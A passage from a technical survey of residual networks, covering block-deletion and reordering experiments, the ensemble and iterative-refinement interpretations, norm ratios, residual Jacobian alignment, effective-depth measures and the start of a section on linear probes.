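With 50 blocks and $D=M=1000$, these expressions come to about 0.16 for the hidden states and 0.04 for the outputs. The constants they omit could change both figures, but the output error also falls faster as the network grows. If $D$ and $M$ are equal and larger than $L$, quadrupling the depth halves the main part of the hidden-state error and divides the output error by roughly four.

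The difference arises because only some directions in the stream reach the output. The error in a hidden state is spread over all $D$ dimensions. The final layer takes a few fixed weighted averages of the state, which largely cancels independent errors. If each number in the state is off by about $s$, the average is off by about $s/\sqrt D$. Substituting $s=\sqrt{D/(LM)}$ gives the term $1/\sqrt{LM}$ in the output error. The remaining term, $D/(LM)$, is the square of the hidden-state error. It appears because errors in different parts of the network interact during training and no longer cancel completely.

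Gibson and Reisinger do not cover convolutions, ReLUs, batch normalisation or changes of stage, so their rates do not carry over directly to an image classifier. The more general geometric point is that two networks can give nearly the same predictions while their streams differ considerably. A comparison that weights every direction in the stream equally will mostly count differences that the final layer averages away.

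## Removing, reordering and truncating blocks

Researchers can easily remove a residual block from a trained network by deleting its branch, because the shortcut still carries the stream to the next block in the right shape and with the same channel numbering. The drop in accuracy gives a first estimate of how much the network relied on that block. Srivastava and colleagues tried this on highway layers in 2015, but experiments by Veit and colleagues a year later shaped the common view of ResNets.

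### Deletions and shuffles

Veit and colleagues trained two pre-activation networks, one with 110 layers (54 blocks) on CIFAR-10 and one with 200 layers (66 blocks) on ImageNet. They did not train the networks to handle missing blocks. After training, they replaced $x+F(x)$ with $x$ in one block at a time and measured the test error. In downsampling blocks, they removed the residual branch and kept the projection. As a control, they trained a 15-layer plain network modelled on VGG, a 2014 design that stacks convolutions one after another. They gave every layer in this network 128 channels so that they could remove any layer.

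Deleting any single layer of the plain network raised its error to about 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. In the residual network, most deletions made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the downsampling blocks. Deleting these raised the error modestly on CIFAR-10 and more on ImageNet.

When Veit and colleagues deleted several blocks at random, error rose smoothly with the number deleted. It rose from about 6% in the intact network to around 20% with 10 of the 54 blocks gone, and with 20 gone the damage was severe. They call the drop in performance up to ten blocks slight, although error had roughly tripled by then. Deleting ten blocks cut the number of routes through the network from $2^{54}$ to $2^{44}$, which leaves about one in a thousand. The paper mistakenly gives this fraction as roughly $10^{-6}$.

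They also swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks and measured the disorder with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for the original order and −1 for a complete reversal. Error again rose smoothly as the order got worse. This is surprising if each block builds on the results of the one before. But Greff and colleagues point out that each block stayed within its own stage, because swapped blocks must have matching shapes.

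Small writes could explain much of this tolerance. Take two blocks with linear branches $A_1$ and $A_2$. In the original order and in the swapped order they compute

$$\begin{aligned}(I+A_2)(I+A_1)&=I+A_1+A_2+A_2A_1,\\(I+A_1)(I+A_2)&=I+A_1+A_2+A_1A_2.\end{aligned}$$

Both versions contain the terms $A_1$ and $A_2$ and differ only in the last product. If each branch changes the stream by about a tenth, each product changes it by about a hundredth. Swapping two blocks can therefore have little effect on the stream even when the blocks do quite different things.

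### Which routes carry the gradient

Veit and colleagues measured gradients along single routes by running the whole network forwards and restricting only the backward pass to one route at a time. They took 1,000 measurements for each number $k$ of branches on the route.

Two opposing trends determine the result. The gradient shrinks roughly exponentially with $k$, while the number of routes through $k$ branches, $\binom{54}{k}$, grows until $k=27$. If every branch multiplies the gradient's size by a factor $r$, routes of length $k$ together contribute an amount proportional to

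$$\binom{54}{k}\,r^{k},$$

which peaks near $k=54r/(1+r)$. Almost all the gradient in the experiment came from routes through 5 to 17 blocks, which are the 10 to 34 layers in the paper's headline result. A peak at 11 blocks corresponds to $r\approx0.26$, so each branch would pass on about a quarter of the gradient. There are some 20,000 times as many routes through 27 branches as through 11, but at this rate each of them carries less than a billionth as much. The routes that matter make up only 0.45% of the total.

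This calculation adds up the sizes of gradients, but gradients are vectors and can partly cancel. The total for each route length is therefore the most those routes could contribute, which may differ from their share of the actual update.

Veit and colleagues also trained a new network with only 23 of its 54 blocks active in each batch, so the average route went through 11.5 branches. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the full network's 6.10%. Training this network evidently does not require long routes. The result doesn't show that eleven successive blocks of computation are enough, because every training image still went through 23 blocks in sequence.

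### The ensemble interpretation

Veit and colleagues concluded that a residual network behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks. An ensemble loses accuracy gradually as members drop out, and so did their ResNet. A plain network has a single route from input to output, which any deletion breaks. Deleting one residual block leaves half of the routes intact. After $d$ deletions from a network of $n$ blocks, the share of routes of length $k$ that survive is

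$$\binom{n-d}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Deleting ten of 54 blocks leaves 34% of the routes through 5 blocks, 1.5% of those through 17 and 0.04% of those through 27. The lost routes are mostly long ones, which contribute little gradient.

Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016), in *Wider or Deeper*, object that these routes are not separate networks. A nonlinear branch applied to a sum cannot be split into one term per route, so $n$ blocks give only $n+1$ terms. By this count the ensemble grows linearly with depth, not exponentially, as Veit and colleagues claim. Wu and colleagues accept the finding that most of the gradient comes through short routes. If the gradient fades out after some number of blocks, they consider a network with many more blocks than that "over-deepened", because its early blocks no longer adapt to the late ones. Their best network had 17 blocks and outperformed a 200-layer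 ResNet on ImageNet, but it was also much wider, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

Greff and colleagues raise a different difficulty. A member of a real ensemble receives the same input whichever other members are missing, but a block in a ResNet receives a stream that lacks the deleted block's write. They suggest that the block still works because the blocks in a stage refine one set of features, so a deletion leaves the next block with a rougher version of its usual input. This would also explain why downsampling blocks matter more, since they begin a new set of features. The number of routes cannot explain this difference, because deleting any block, downsampling or not, removes exactly half of them.

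The contrast with the plain network is also weaker evidence than it looks. In a plain network each layer has its own arbitrary channel numbering, so deleting a layer gives the next one input whose channels mean something else. The network would fail even if the deleted layer had been doing very little. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019) used a gentler test, resetting one layer of a trained network to its initial random weights and leaving the others unchanged. In VGG networks on CIFAR-10, resetting an early layer ruined performance, but resetting a later one did little damage. A plain network has only one route under either test, so the number of routes cannot explain why deletion is so much more destructive than resetting.

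More recently, Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, offered a formal basis for the ensemble view. They multiply every branch by a number $\lambda$ and expand the network around its starting state $z$:

$$R(z)=z+\lambda\sum_{i}F_i(z)+\lambda^2\sum_{i<j}F_j'(z)\,F_i(z)+O(\lambda^3).$$

The first sum has one term per block, each computed from the same input $z$, as in a real ensemble. The second has one term for each pair of blocks. In a network with 54 blocks, deleting one block removes one of the 54 single terms and 53 of the 1,431 pair terms.

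Each pair term applies a linear approximation of the later branch, using its Jacobian $F_j'(z)$ at $z$, to the earlier block's write, so it is not a two-block network. Dherin and Munn also acknowledge that the ensemble members share parameters and that the terms beyond pairs are much harder to interpret. The first few terms describe the network well only if $\lambda$ is small, but a standard ResNet has $\lambda=1$. Where the expansion works well, the ensemble view adds little to the observation that each block changes the stream slightly.

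### Blocks that the network cannot lose

In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) found that the damage from deleting a block can depend greatly on which block is deleted, so the number of surviving routes cannot fully determine it. They deleted single blocks from four pre-activation networks trained on CIFAR-10. Two had projection shortcuts between stages. The other two kept the same number of channels throughout, and one of them shrank its grid with average pooling.

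| Network | Blocks | Projection shortcuts | Effect of losing the first block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-110 | 54 | 2 | Mild |
| Wide ResNet | 12 | 2 | Mild |
| Average-pooling ResNet | 30 | None | Catastrophic |
| Single-representation ResNet | 10 | None | Catastrophic |

Removing either the first or the last block of the single-representation network leaves 512 of its 1,024 routes, but removing the first ruins performance, while most deletions of a later block have minimal effect. Jastrzębski and colleagues attribute this to the layers that no shortcut bypasses. Every route passes through three convolutions in a network with two projections but only one in a network without them, so the first block has to do the early processing that the other networks do elsewhere.

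In the blog post *Residual Streams*, George Ogden truncated trained ResNets by removing more and more blocks from the start or the end. Accuracy changed sharply whenever the cut reached a downsampling block. Cutting from the end did less harm, and many late blocks could be removed before accuracy fell much. Part of this difference comes from the procedure. After a cut at the end, only the classifier receives an unfamiliar input. After a cut at the start, every remaining block does, and each may make the mismatch worse. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran a milder version by attaching the classifier after each block of the last stage. Accuracy rose only gradually from block to block in all four of their networks.

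Early blocks are not the most important in every residual network. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) deleted every run of consecutive blocks from a family of vision transformers. The models tolerated losing long runs near the start or shorter runs near the end, but not the blocks in between. Ogden also found a sharp change in accuracy in RoBERTa, a language transformer, at layer 20 of 24 in the larger version and layer 9 of 12 in the smaller one. All of RoBERTa's layers have the same shape, and Ogden could not explain the changes. Which blocks a network can spare evidently depends on what it has learned as well as on where its layers change shape.

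Robustness also depends on the difficulty of the task. When Zhang and colleagues applied their reset test to ResNets, they found sensitive layers in every stage, whereas VGG networks had them only near the input. On CIFAR-10, many blocks with identity shortcuts could be reset, or even given new random weights, without harm. On ImageNet, many more of these blocks were sensitive, especially in small networks such as ResNet-18. Veit and colleagues found their robustness in very deep networks, so their result is a poor guide to ResNet-18, which has only eight blocks.

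### What deletion cannot show

A block can contribute to a computation even if deleting it does no harm. Suppose a later block checks whether some channel exceeds 1, and two earlier blocks each add 1.5 to that channel when a wheel is present. Deleting either one leaves 1.5, which still passes the check, but deleting both leaves 0, which fails. Testing one block at a time would therefore make both seem unimportant.

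Zhang and colleagues' error rates show redundancy of this kind on a large scale. For all the blocks of each network except the first in each stage, they compared the error rate after resetting one block in the trained network with the error rate of a network trained without any of them.

| Network and data | Full network | One block reset (average) | Trained without these blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
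| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40% | 9.77% | 9.23% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54% | 8.74% | 9.23% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54% | 41.50% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74% | 32.42% | 41.50% |

Resetting one block of ResNet-152 on ImageNet lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average, but doing without all the blocks lowers it by almost ten. On CIFAR-10, doing without the same blocks lowers accuracy by only 0.7 points, so most of the network's depth is superfluous there. In a trained ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues reset at once all the layers that could each be reset alone without harm, and the network performed poorly. By choosing more carefully, they could reset about half of the layers together with a much smaller loss in performance.

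Deleting a block can also overstate how much information it contributes. A block might add 5 to some channel for every image. That constant contains no information about the image, but later blocks were trained with it present, and their batch normalisation uses statistics that include it. Deleting the block shifts all their inputs, and accuracy may collapse for that reason alone. Replacing what the block adds with its average over many images would keep the constant and remove only the part that varies. Even then, the later blocks would receive combinations of values that no real image produces.

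Overall accuracy can also obscure specialised functions. If a block matters only for one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and each class has the same number of test images, removing it can lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Someone looking for the block that detects a particular kind of dog could easily overlook it because the drop is so small.

### Effective depth

Because short routes carry most of the gradient, researchers have looked for a better measure of depth than the number of layers. *The Effective Depth Paradox* (Fischer and Pitts, 2026) defines a convolutional network's *effective depth* as the average number of layers on a route from input to output. The shortest route through ResNet-50 has 2 layers and the longest has 50, which gives an effective depth of 26. The effective depth is 18 for ResNet-34 and 10 for ResNet-18. VGG-19 has only one route, so its effective depth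 is 19.

This number depends only on the architecture, so an untrained ResNet-50 has the same effective depth as a trained one. To account for training, Fischer and Pitts also weighted each route by its share of the gradient, which lowered the effective depth by 12–17% in three ResNets and GoogLeNet, the first Inception network. The drop was far larger in Veit and colleagues' much deeper network, from an average of 27 blocks to about 11. The gradient's concentration in short routes therefore seems to vary a good deal between networks or between ways of measuring it.

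It is also unclear whether effective depth predicts performance better than the number of layers does. Across eight networks trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of layers and 0.93 with effective depth, and Fischer and Pitts say they cannot separate the two. The networks reached only 69–76% accuracy, whereas ResNets trained by He and colleagues had exceeded 93% on the same data ten years earlier, so the results may reflect this training procedure more than the architectures.

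Research on transformers sometimes uses the same term differently. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use it to mean the sequential computation that a model can put to use, which they judge by the benefit of adding layers. They trained language models of about 400 million parameters, making the deeper ones narrower, and a longer average route did not guarantee more useful computation. With ordinary residual connections, going from 16 to 32 layers doubled the length of the average route but raised the validation loss from 2.759 to 2.782. In a design whose layers can draw directly on the outputs of all earlier layers, the same change lowered the loss from 2.751 to 2.718.

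### What layers compute only together

Deleting blocks one at a time cannot reveal how they depend on one another, but comparing several deletions can. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, do this for language transformers. Let $F^{S}(h)$ be the result of running only the layers in the set $S$, in their usual order, on a state $h$. The part that layers 1 and 2 produce only together is

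$$U_{\{1,2\}}(h)=F^{\{1,2\}}(h)-F^{\{1\}}(h)-F^{\{2\}}(h)+h.$$

For example, suppose a channel starts at 2, the first layer adds 2, and the second adds half of what it receives. Both layers together give 6, the first alone gives 4, and the second alone gives 3. The joint part is $6-4-3+2=1$, which is how much more the second layer writes because the first one ran. It would be zero if the layers worked independently. For larger groups, the formula adds and subtracts the results of all subsets in the same way, leaving only the part that requires every layer in the group.

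Kim and Lim applied this to neighbouring layers in seven models and measured the ratio of the joint part's size to that of the last layer's write. For pairs, the average ratio was 0.30–0.43 at the start of training or in the earliest version available, and 0.52–0.80 at the end. For groups of six, it rose from at most 0.07 to between 0.37 and 1.40. In these transformers, large groups of layers work almost independently at first, and training makes them depend on one another.

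They then subtracted the joint part from the stream and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same size at the same place. Removing the joint part raised perplexity more than the control did in all 35 combinations of model and group size, though the margin varied widely. For groups of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, removing the joint part multiplied perplexity by 809, while removing the random vector multiplied it by 2.0. For groups of four in Amber-7B, the factors were 1.1 and 1.04.

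This is strong evidence against treating the layers of these language models as independent members of an ensemble. The formula also applies to the blocks within one stage of a pre-activation ResNet, but Kim and Lim measured no convolutional networks, so the size of the joint part there is not yet known. The method also shares a weakness with ordinary deletion, because computing $U$ requires running layers on states that lack earlier writes, and such states did not occur in training.

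## How large each block's addition is and where it points

Deleting a block does not show whether its addition was small, redundant or irrelevant to the prediction. Researchers have therefore also measured the additions directly, recording each one's direction and its length relative to the stream it joins. Much of this work tests some version of the *iterative refinement* hypothesis, which holds that the blocks in a stage improve one set of features instead of computing new ones.

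### The refinement hypothesis

In 2016 Greff and colleagues proposed that the first block of a stage produces a rough version of the stage's features and that the remaining blocks refine it. If the first block detects simple shapes, the later blocks also detect simple shapes, but more accurately. The level of abstraction changes at the projection between stages.

They expressed this as a condition on errors. Let $a_i^k$ be the value of feature $i$ after block $k$, and let $A_i$ be the value that the stage is approaching for the same image. The feature keeps its identity if, for every block,

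$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[a_i^k-A_i\bigr]=0,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images. Each block's output may be far off for a single image, but it must not be too high or too low on average. Subtracting the condition for block $k-1$ from the condition for block $k$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[a_i^k-a_i^{k-1}\bigr]=\mathbb{E}[F_i]=0,$$

so the average write to each feature should be zero.

To test this, Greff and colleagues ran 5,000 ImageNet validation images through a trained ResNet-50. For each number in the stream, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the error over the images, then averaged both over all channels and positions. In the first three stages, the mean error was close to zero after every block. The standard deviation shrank from block to block within each stage, which they took as a sign that the estimates were converging. Stage 4 did not fit this pattern, because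 its earlier outputs were too low on average.

### What normalisation and arithmetic already produce

These results support the hypothesis less than they seem to, because averaging over channels lets errors cancel: if one channel is too high by 1 and another too low by 1, the mean error is zero. In *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets*, Brock, De and Smith (2021) square each channel's mean before averaging to prevent this. They found that the squared means grew steadily within each stage of an untrained 600-layer pre-activation network. The last convolution on each branch of that network receives the output of a ReLU, which is never negative, so the convolution's output rarely averages to zero in any one channel.

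Even if a block's addition had a zero mean in every channel, that would not show that features keep their meaning. Suppose a channel is 1 for images with fur and 0 for all others, and a block overwrites it so that it is 1 for images with wheels and 0 for all others. If fur and wheels are equally common, the block's average addition is zero, yet the channel now represents wheels instead of fur.

Batch normalisation also pushes the mean towards zero, as Greff and colleagues acknowledge. Each branch of ResNet-50 ends in a batch normalisation, which gives every channel a mean equal to its learned offset. The offset usually starts at zero, so the writes have zero mean before training. Training can change the offsets, so the result in the first three stages was not guaranteed. The ReLU after the addition can only raise values, so the block's output rises on average by at least the mean write. Such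 an upward drift would make a stage's earlier outputs too low, as may have happened in stage 4.

Greff and colleagues also trained the network without batch normalisation. This version fitted the training images better, but its top-5 error on new images (how often the right class is missing from its five best guesses) rose from 7.17% to 9.40%. Repeating the estimation test on this version would be a cleaner check, because nothing in its design sets the mean of the writes.

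A simpler explanation for the shrinking standard deviation is that fewer writes remain after each block. Nobody can observe $A_i$, so the natural stand-in for it is the value at the end of the stage. With that choice, and ignoring the ReLU after each addition, the error after a block is minus the sum of the remaining writes. If those writes were independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, the error's standard deviation would fall from $\sqrt5\approx2.2$ with five blocks to go to 1 with one block to go, even if the blocks weren't refining anything.

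Small writes don't need a special explanation either. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, calculate how large they are before training. With random weights, a write is uncorrelated with the stream, so their variances add. Batch normalisation keeps the variance of each write near 1 however large the stream has become. The stream entering block $l$ therefore has a variance of about $l$, and the ratio of the write's length to the stream's is

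$$\frac{\|F_l(x_l)\|}{\|x_l\|}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}.$$

By the sixteenth block this *norm ratio* has fallen to a quarter. Brock and colleagues found the same linear growth in variance in their 600-layer network, but the variance fell back to about 1 at the start of each new stage, so the norm ratio is high again there.

Very deep networks seem to need these small writes to train. De and Smith removed batch normalisation from 1,000-layer networks and instead multiplied each branch by a learnable number $\alpha$. Training failed when $\alpha$ started at 1, but when it started at one over the square root of the number of blocks, the networks reached 94.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 94.6% with batch normalisation. We should therefore expect small writes in late blocks, so evidence for refinement has to come from the direction of these writes or from how training changes their size.

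### Writing against the loss gradient

Jastrzębski and colleagues gave refinement a definition that involves the task. Let $\mathcal{E}(x)$ be the loss when the classifier reads the state $x$ directly, which is possible anywhere in the last stage. If the last write is small, a first-order expansion gives

$$\mathcal{E}(x_L)=\mathcal{E}\bigl(x_{L-1}+F_{L-1}(x_{L-1})\bigr)\approx\mathcal{E}(x_{L-1})+F_{L-1}(x_{L-1})\cdot\nabla\mathcal{E}(x_{L-1}).$$

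Expanding $\mathcal{E}(x_{L-1})$ in the same way, and so on back to block $l$, gives

$$\mathcal{E}(x_L)\approx\mathcal{E}(x_l)+\sum_{i=l}^{L-1}F_i(x_i)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{E}(x_i).$$

Training lowers the left-hand side, and it can do so by making the products on the right negative. Each block's addition would then point partly against the gradient, much like a step of gradient descent. Unlike gradient descent, which uses the correct label to change the weights, a block changes the stream for one image without access to the label, so it can only move the stream in a direction that usually helps for similar images.

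The expansion holds only for short steps. Take a loss of $x^2/2$ and a state of $x=1$, where the gradient is 1. A write of −0.5 should lower the loss by 0.5, and it actually lowers it by 0.375. A write of −3 should lower it by 3, but it overshoots and raises the loss from 0.5 to 2. Jastrzębski and colleagues therefore measured the norm ratio as well as the cosine between write and gradient,

$$\cos\theta_i=\frac{F_i(x_i)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{E}(x_i)}{\|F_i(x_i)\|\,\|\nabla\mathcal{E}(x_i)\|},$$

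which is −1 if the write points straight against the gradient and 0 if the two are perpendicular.

Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the length of each block's write relative to its input in the four pre-activation networks from their deletion experiments. In the two networks without projection shortcuts, this ratio was highest in the first few blocks, where it reached 2, and fell steadily after that. The idealised calculation for an untrained network gives only about 1 for the first block, so training seems to have made these early writes larger. ResNet-110 and the wide ResNet, which have projections, showed the same pattern much more weakly. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks learn new representations when the rest of the network has too few layers to do so, and that later blocks mostly refine existing ones.

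A block must make a large addition to create a new representation, but a large addition doesn't prove that it has created one. For example, a block with $F(x)=x$ has a norm ratio of 1 but only doubles the scale of its input. Deleting the first block was catastrophic in the same two networks, which makes the conclusion more convincing. The norm ratios of blocks in the last stage also tended to grow during training, so training didn't make those additions small.

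The cosine between a block's addition and the loss gradient was negative on average for every block, and more negative for later blocks. This held for training and validation images, and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The result is evidence that blocks move the stream in a useful direction, though the cosine has to be negative if the steps are short and the loss falls from block to block.

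At the last block of ResNet-110, the cosine was about −0.1, so only about 1% (0.1²) of the squared length of the block's addition lies along the gradient. "A step of gradient descent" therefore describes only a small component of what the block adds. The rest has no first-order effect on the loss for that image. It might affect the loss through curvature, or it might do nothing.

### Which images the late blocks change

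If late blocks make only small corrections, they should mainly affect images the network is unsure about. Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this by attaching the final classifier of ResNet-110 after each of its last five blocks. They looked at *borderline* images, where a change of less than 10 percentage points in probability would flip the prediction to or from the correct class. The next block corrected a sizeable share of the borderline mistakes, while accuracy on all images hardly changed. On test images, however, the last block raised the loss, partly by making the network do worse on images it had already classified correctly.

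They also applied the last block 20 more times, which should work if the procedure is truly iterative. This made the activations explode until they scaled down the block's addition. With scaling, accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only about 51 such images on average, so the gain was about five more correct answers. The loss fell on the training set but rose on the test set.

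If late blocks perform the same refinement, they should be able to share one set of weights. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 in which the blocks from the fifth onwards in each stage shared weights. It did worse than an ordinary 38-layer network with about as many parameters until they gave each repetition its own batch normalisation.

| Network, CIFAR-10 | Parameters | Test error |
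|---|---|---|
| ResNet-38 | About 570,000 | 6.99% |
| ResNet-110, late blocks shared | About 570,000 | 6.62% |
| ResNet-110, no sharing | About 1,740,000 | 6.13% |

Repeating one block is thus better than leaving out the extra blocks, but worse than letting each block learn its own weights. The late blocks have much in common but are not interchangeable.

### Residual Jacobians

A write's direction for one image does not show how the block would respond if its input changed slightly. Li and Papyan measured this response with the *Residual Jacobian* $J_i$, the Jacobian of block $i$'s output without the part that comes from the shortcut. They split each one by singular value decomposition,

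$$J_i=U_iS_iV_i^{\top}.$$

The block maps each column of $V_i$, an input direction, to the matching column of $U_i$, an output direction, and stretches it by the matching singular value in $S_i$. For a convolutional block with 64 channels on a 16×16 grid, the matrix has 16,384 rows and columns, so Li and Papyan computed only the top 10 to 30 singular values and vectors.

They found a pattern that they call *Residual Alignment*, which has four properties:

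1. The states of one image lie on a line at equal distances.
2. The top input and output directions of a block match each other, and match those of other blocks.
3. In fully connected networks, the rank of each Jacobian is at most the number of classes, so a block responds to changes in only that many directions.
4. The top singular value falls as one over depth.

To test the second property, they used the top directions of one block to rewrite the Jacobian of another, as $U_j^{\top}J_iV_j$. If two blocks share their directions, the result has large values only on its diagonal. This pattern appeared for almost every pair of blocks in trained networks, while untrained networks showed no alignment. To test the fourth property, they plotted the reciprocal of the top singular value against depth in a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10. The points fell on a line with a slope of 0.992,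 where exact agreement would give 1.

The first property follows from the other three in a simple case. With two classes, suppose every block responds to a single shared direction $u$, a vector of length 1, with singular value $1/i$. Suppose also that the linear approximation is exact and includes no constant term. Then

$$x_{i+1}=\Bigl(I+\frac{1}{i}\,uu^{\top}\Bigr)x_i.$$

Only the part of the state along $u$ changes, and block $i$ multiplies it by $1+1/i$. Starting from 1, it becomes 2, then 3, then 4. Each block adds the same amount because the singular value falls exactly as fast as the state grows.

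This gives a norm ratio that also falls with depth, but faster than in De and Smith's calculation for random weights. Counting only the part of the stream along $u$, the ratios are:

| Block | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes in unrelated directions, $1/\sqrt l$ | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Equal writes in one direction, $1/l$ | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The norm ratio can fall whether the blocks do unrelated things or all do the same thing.

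### The control and its limits

Li and Papyan trained a fully connected network with and without shortcuts, using eight blocks because a 16-block version without shortcuts failed to train. Without shortcuts, the top directions of different blocks no longer aligned. Randomly skipping blocks during training strengthened the alignment, as expected if skipping makes blocks more interchangeable.

The control shows that shortcuts are necessary for this kind of alignment, but it is limited evidence about plain networks. Their layers don't share a numbering of units, so directions in two distant layers could fail to match even if the layers did closely related work. A fairer test would compare the output directions of one layer with the input directions of the next, which do share a numbering. Li and Papyan cite a related theoretical result that in deep networks without nonlinearities, the singular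 vectors of consecutive weight matrices align at the flattest solutions.

The trained networks were also far from standard. Most had 16 blocks of constant width, or a single change of resolution, and the largest images came from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 58.3% for the fully connected network and 87–89% for the convolutional ones, compared with 93.5% for De and Smith's 16-layer network. The weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was 0.1 for convolutional networks, 200 times De and Smith's setting. Li and Papyan report that strong weight decay strengthens the alignment. A possible explanation comes from their theoretical model, in which large Jacobians are penalized and the way to separate two classes with the smallest penalty is for every block to push along one direction and ignore all others.

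The four properties also apply only to Jacobians measured on training images. Li and Papyan found exponential growth instead of the one-over-depth pattern at points on the boundary between classes. Even on training images, the pattern held only for roughly the last blocks. Plots of a 16-block network show about ten separate states, with the others crowded together near the start.

Evidence from transformers is mixed. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) reports that Jacobian directions align across depth in language models, as they do in ResNets. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measured how closely the top 64 output directions of one layer align with the top input directions of the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. After removing the shortcut's contribution, it found an alignment of only 0.019 in Llama, 1.2 times the chance level.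 Alignment was stronger in the middle layers of the language model OLMo but never exceeded 0.15. The two papers use different measures, so their results need not contradict each other, but strong alignment is not a general consequence of having a residual stream.

### Slowing down or moving at constant speed

All these accounts describe a stream in which late blocks make modest changes in a shared set of coordinates, but they differ on how those changes relate to one another. If blocks correct an estimate, the corrections should get smaller as the estimate improves, and the remaining distance to the final state shrinks roughly geometrically. Under Residual Alignment, the steps stay equal in size to the end, so the distance shrinks linearly. Greff and colleagues' finding that the spread shrinks cannot settle which account is right, because even random additions would produce it.

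Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?*, tested this difference directly. In a small ResNet trained to solve a simple numerical problem, they kept applying the last block after the network had reached the answer, and the estimate moved past the answer at the same speed. In ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10, every stage smoothly approached its final estimate, but Lippl and colleagues conclude that ordinary training does not produce a convergent method. Limiting how strongly each branch can stretch its input made the networks convergent but less accurate. These results favour a constant-speed picture, at least near the end of a stage.

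Zero-mean writes are easier to reconcile with steady movement. If a block moves images of one class along $u$ and equally many images of another class along $-u$ by the same amount, its average write is zero even though it sends a nonzero write to every image.

The gradient results are harder to reconcile with the alignment model. In Li and Papyan's two-class model, every block's addition points exactly against the gradient, a cosine of −1, whereas Jastrzębski and colleagues measured about −0.1 at the end of ResNet-110. The networks, number of classes and weight decay all differ, so the discrepancy doesn't refute the model, but it does suggest that most of what a normally trained block adds lies outside the simple motion the model describes.

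### Why small or similar writes do not mean idle layers

A small write from a late layer can still change the prediction, because the classifier may read a direction in which the stream has only a small component. Suppose the state is (100, 0.2) and the prediction depends on whether the second number is positive. Adding (0, −0.5) reverses the prediction, though it is only 0.5% as long as the state vector.

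In September 2026 Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, showed that addition alone can make a deep network look shallow. Their *effective depth* measures how many distinct states the stream passes through, so it differs from the average route length and the useful sequential computation that other researchers call by the same name. Let $\varrho(k)$ be the average similarity, between 0 and 1, of states $k$ layers apart. Then

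$$D_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{L}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\left(1-\frac kL\right)\varrho(k)}.$$

This equals the number of layers $L$ if all the states are unrelated, and 1 if they are all the same apart from scale.

Now suppose that every layer writes something entirely new, with equal size and no correlation with any other write, and ignore the starting state. The states after layers $i$ and $j$ still share their first $i$ writes, which gives them a similarity of $i/j$. Substituting this into the formula gives

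$$D_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{2L}{L+1},$$

which is below 2 at any depth. With two layers, for example, the similarity is 1/2 and the effective depth is $2/(1+\tfrac12)=\tfrac43$. A 32-layer network whose layers have nothing in common would score 1.94.

Gahtan and colleagues measured sixteen language models with 6 to 64 layers. Fifteen had effective depths between 1.08 and 1.54, 21–44% below the value for unrelated writes. Gemma-3-12B scored 2.30, but it also fell below that value once they corrected for unusually large activations. Correlations between the writes largely explained the gap, while the starting state and differences in write size did not. Using random weights instead of trained ones in nine models changed the effective depth per layer by at most 0.018, so most of the low score comes from the architecture.

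Correlated additions may still all be necessary. Suppose ten layers each add 0.1 to the same channel, and a later layer responds only when the total exceeds 0.95. The ten additions point in the same direction, but removing any one of them lowers the total to 0.9, and the later layer no longer responds.

A more varied stream is not necessarily better. Gahtan and colleagues weakened the shortcuts of a 12-layer transformer that predicts text letter by letter. Its effective depth stayed about the same when they multiplied the shortcuts by 0.75 and nearly tripled when they multiplied them by 0.25, but at 0.25 the model learned little more than how common each letter is.

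They restrict their empirical claims to language models and report no comparable measurement for ResNets. But the formula for unrelated writes depends only on addition, so it also applies within a stage of a pre-activation ResNet. An 18-block stage of ResNet-110 would score about 1.9 even if each block computed something that no other block did.

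## Reading labels and concepts from the stream at each depth

Researchers find out what information the stream holds by testing for one thing at a time, such as the class of the object in a photograph, at every depth. The size and direction of a block's write do not show this information. Most researchers train a new linear probe for each depth. Others apply the network's own classifier to an early state, which can give a very different result.

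### ResNet-50 at its sixteen additions

Let $h_l$ be the state at depth $l$. A linear probe for $D$ classes computes

$$f_l(h_l)=\mathrm{softmax}(W_l h_l+b_l),\qquad \mathrm{softmax}(z)_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{D}e^{z_j}}.$$

The softmax turns $D$ scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The network stays frozen, and training adjusts only $W_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. This problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Differences between depths therefore come from the states rather than from luck in fitting the probes.

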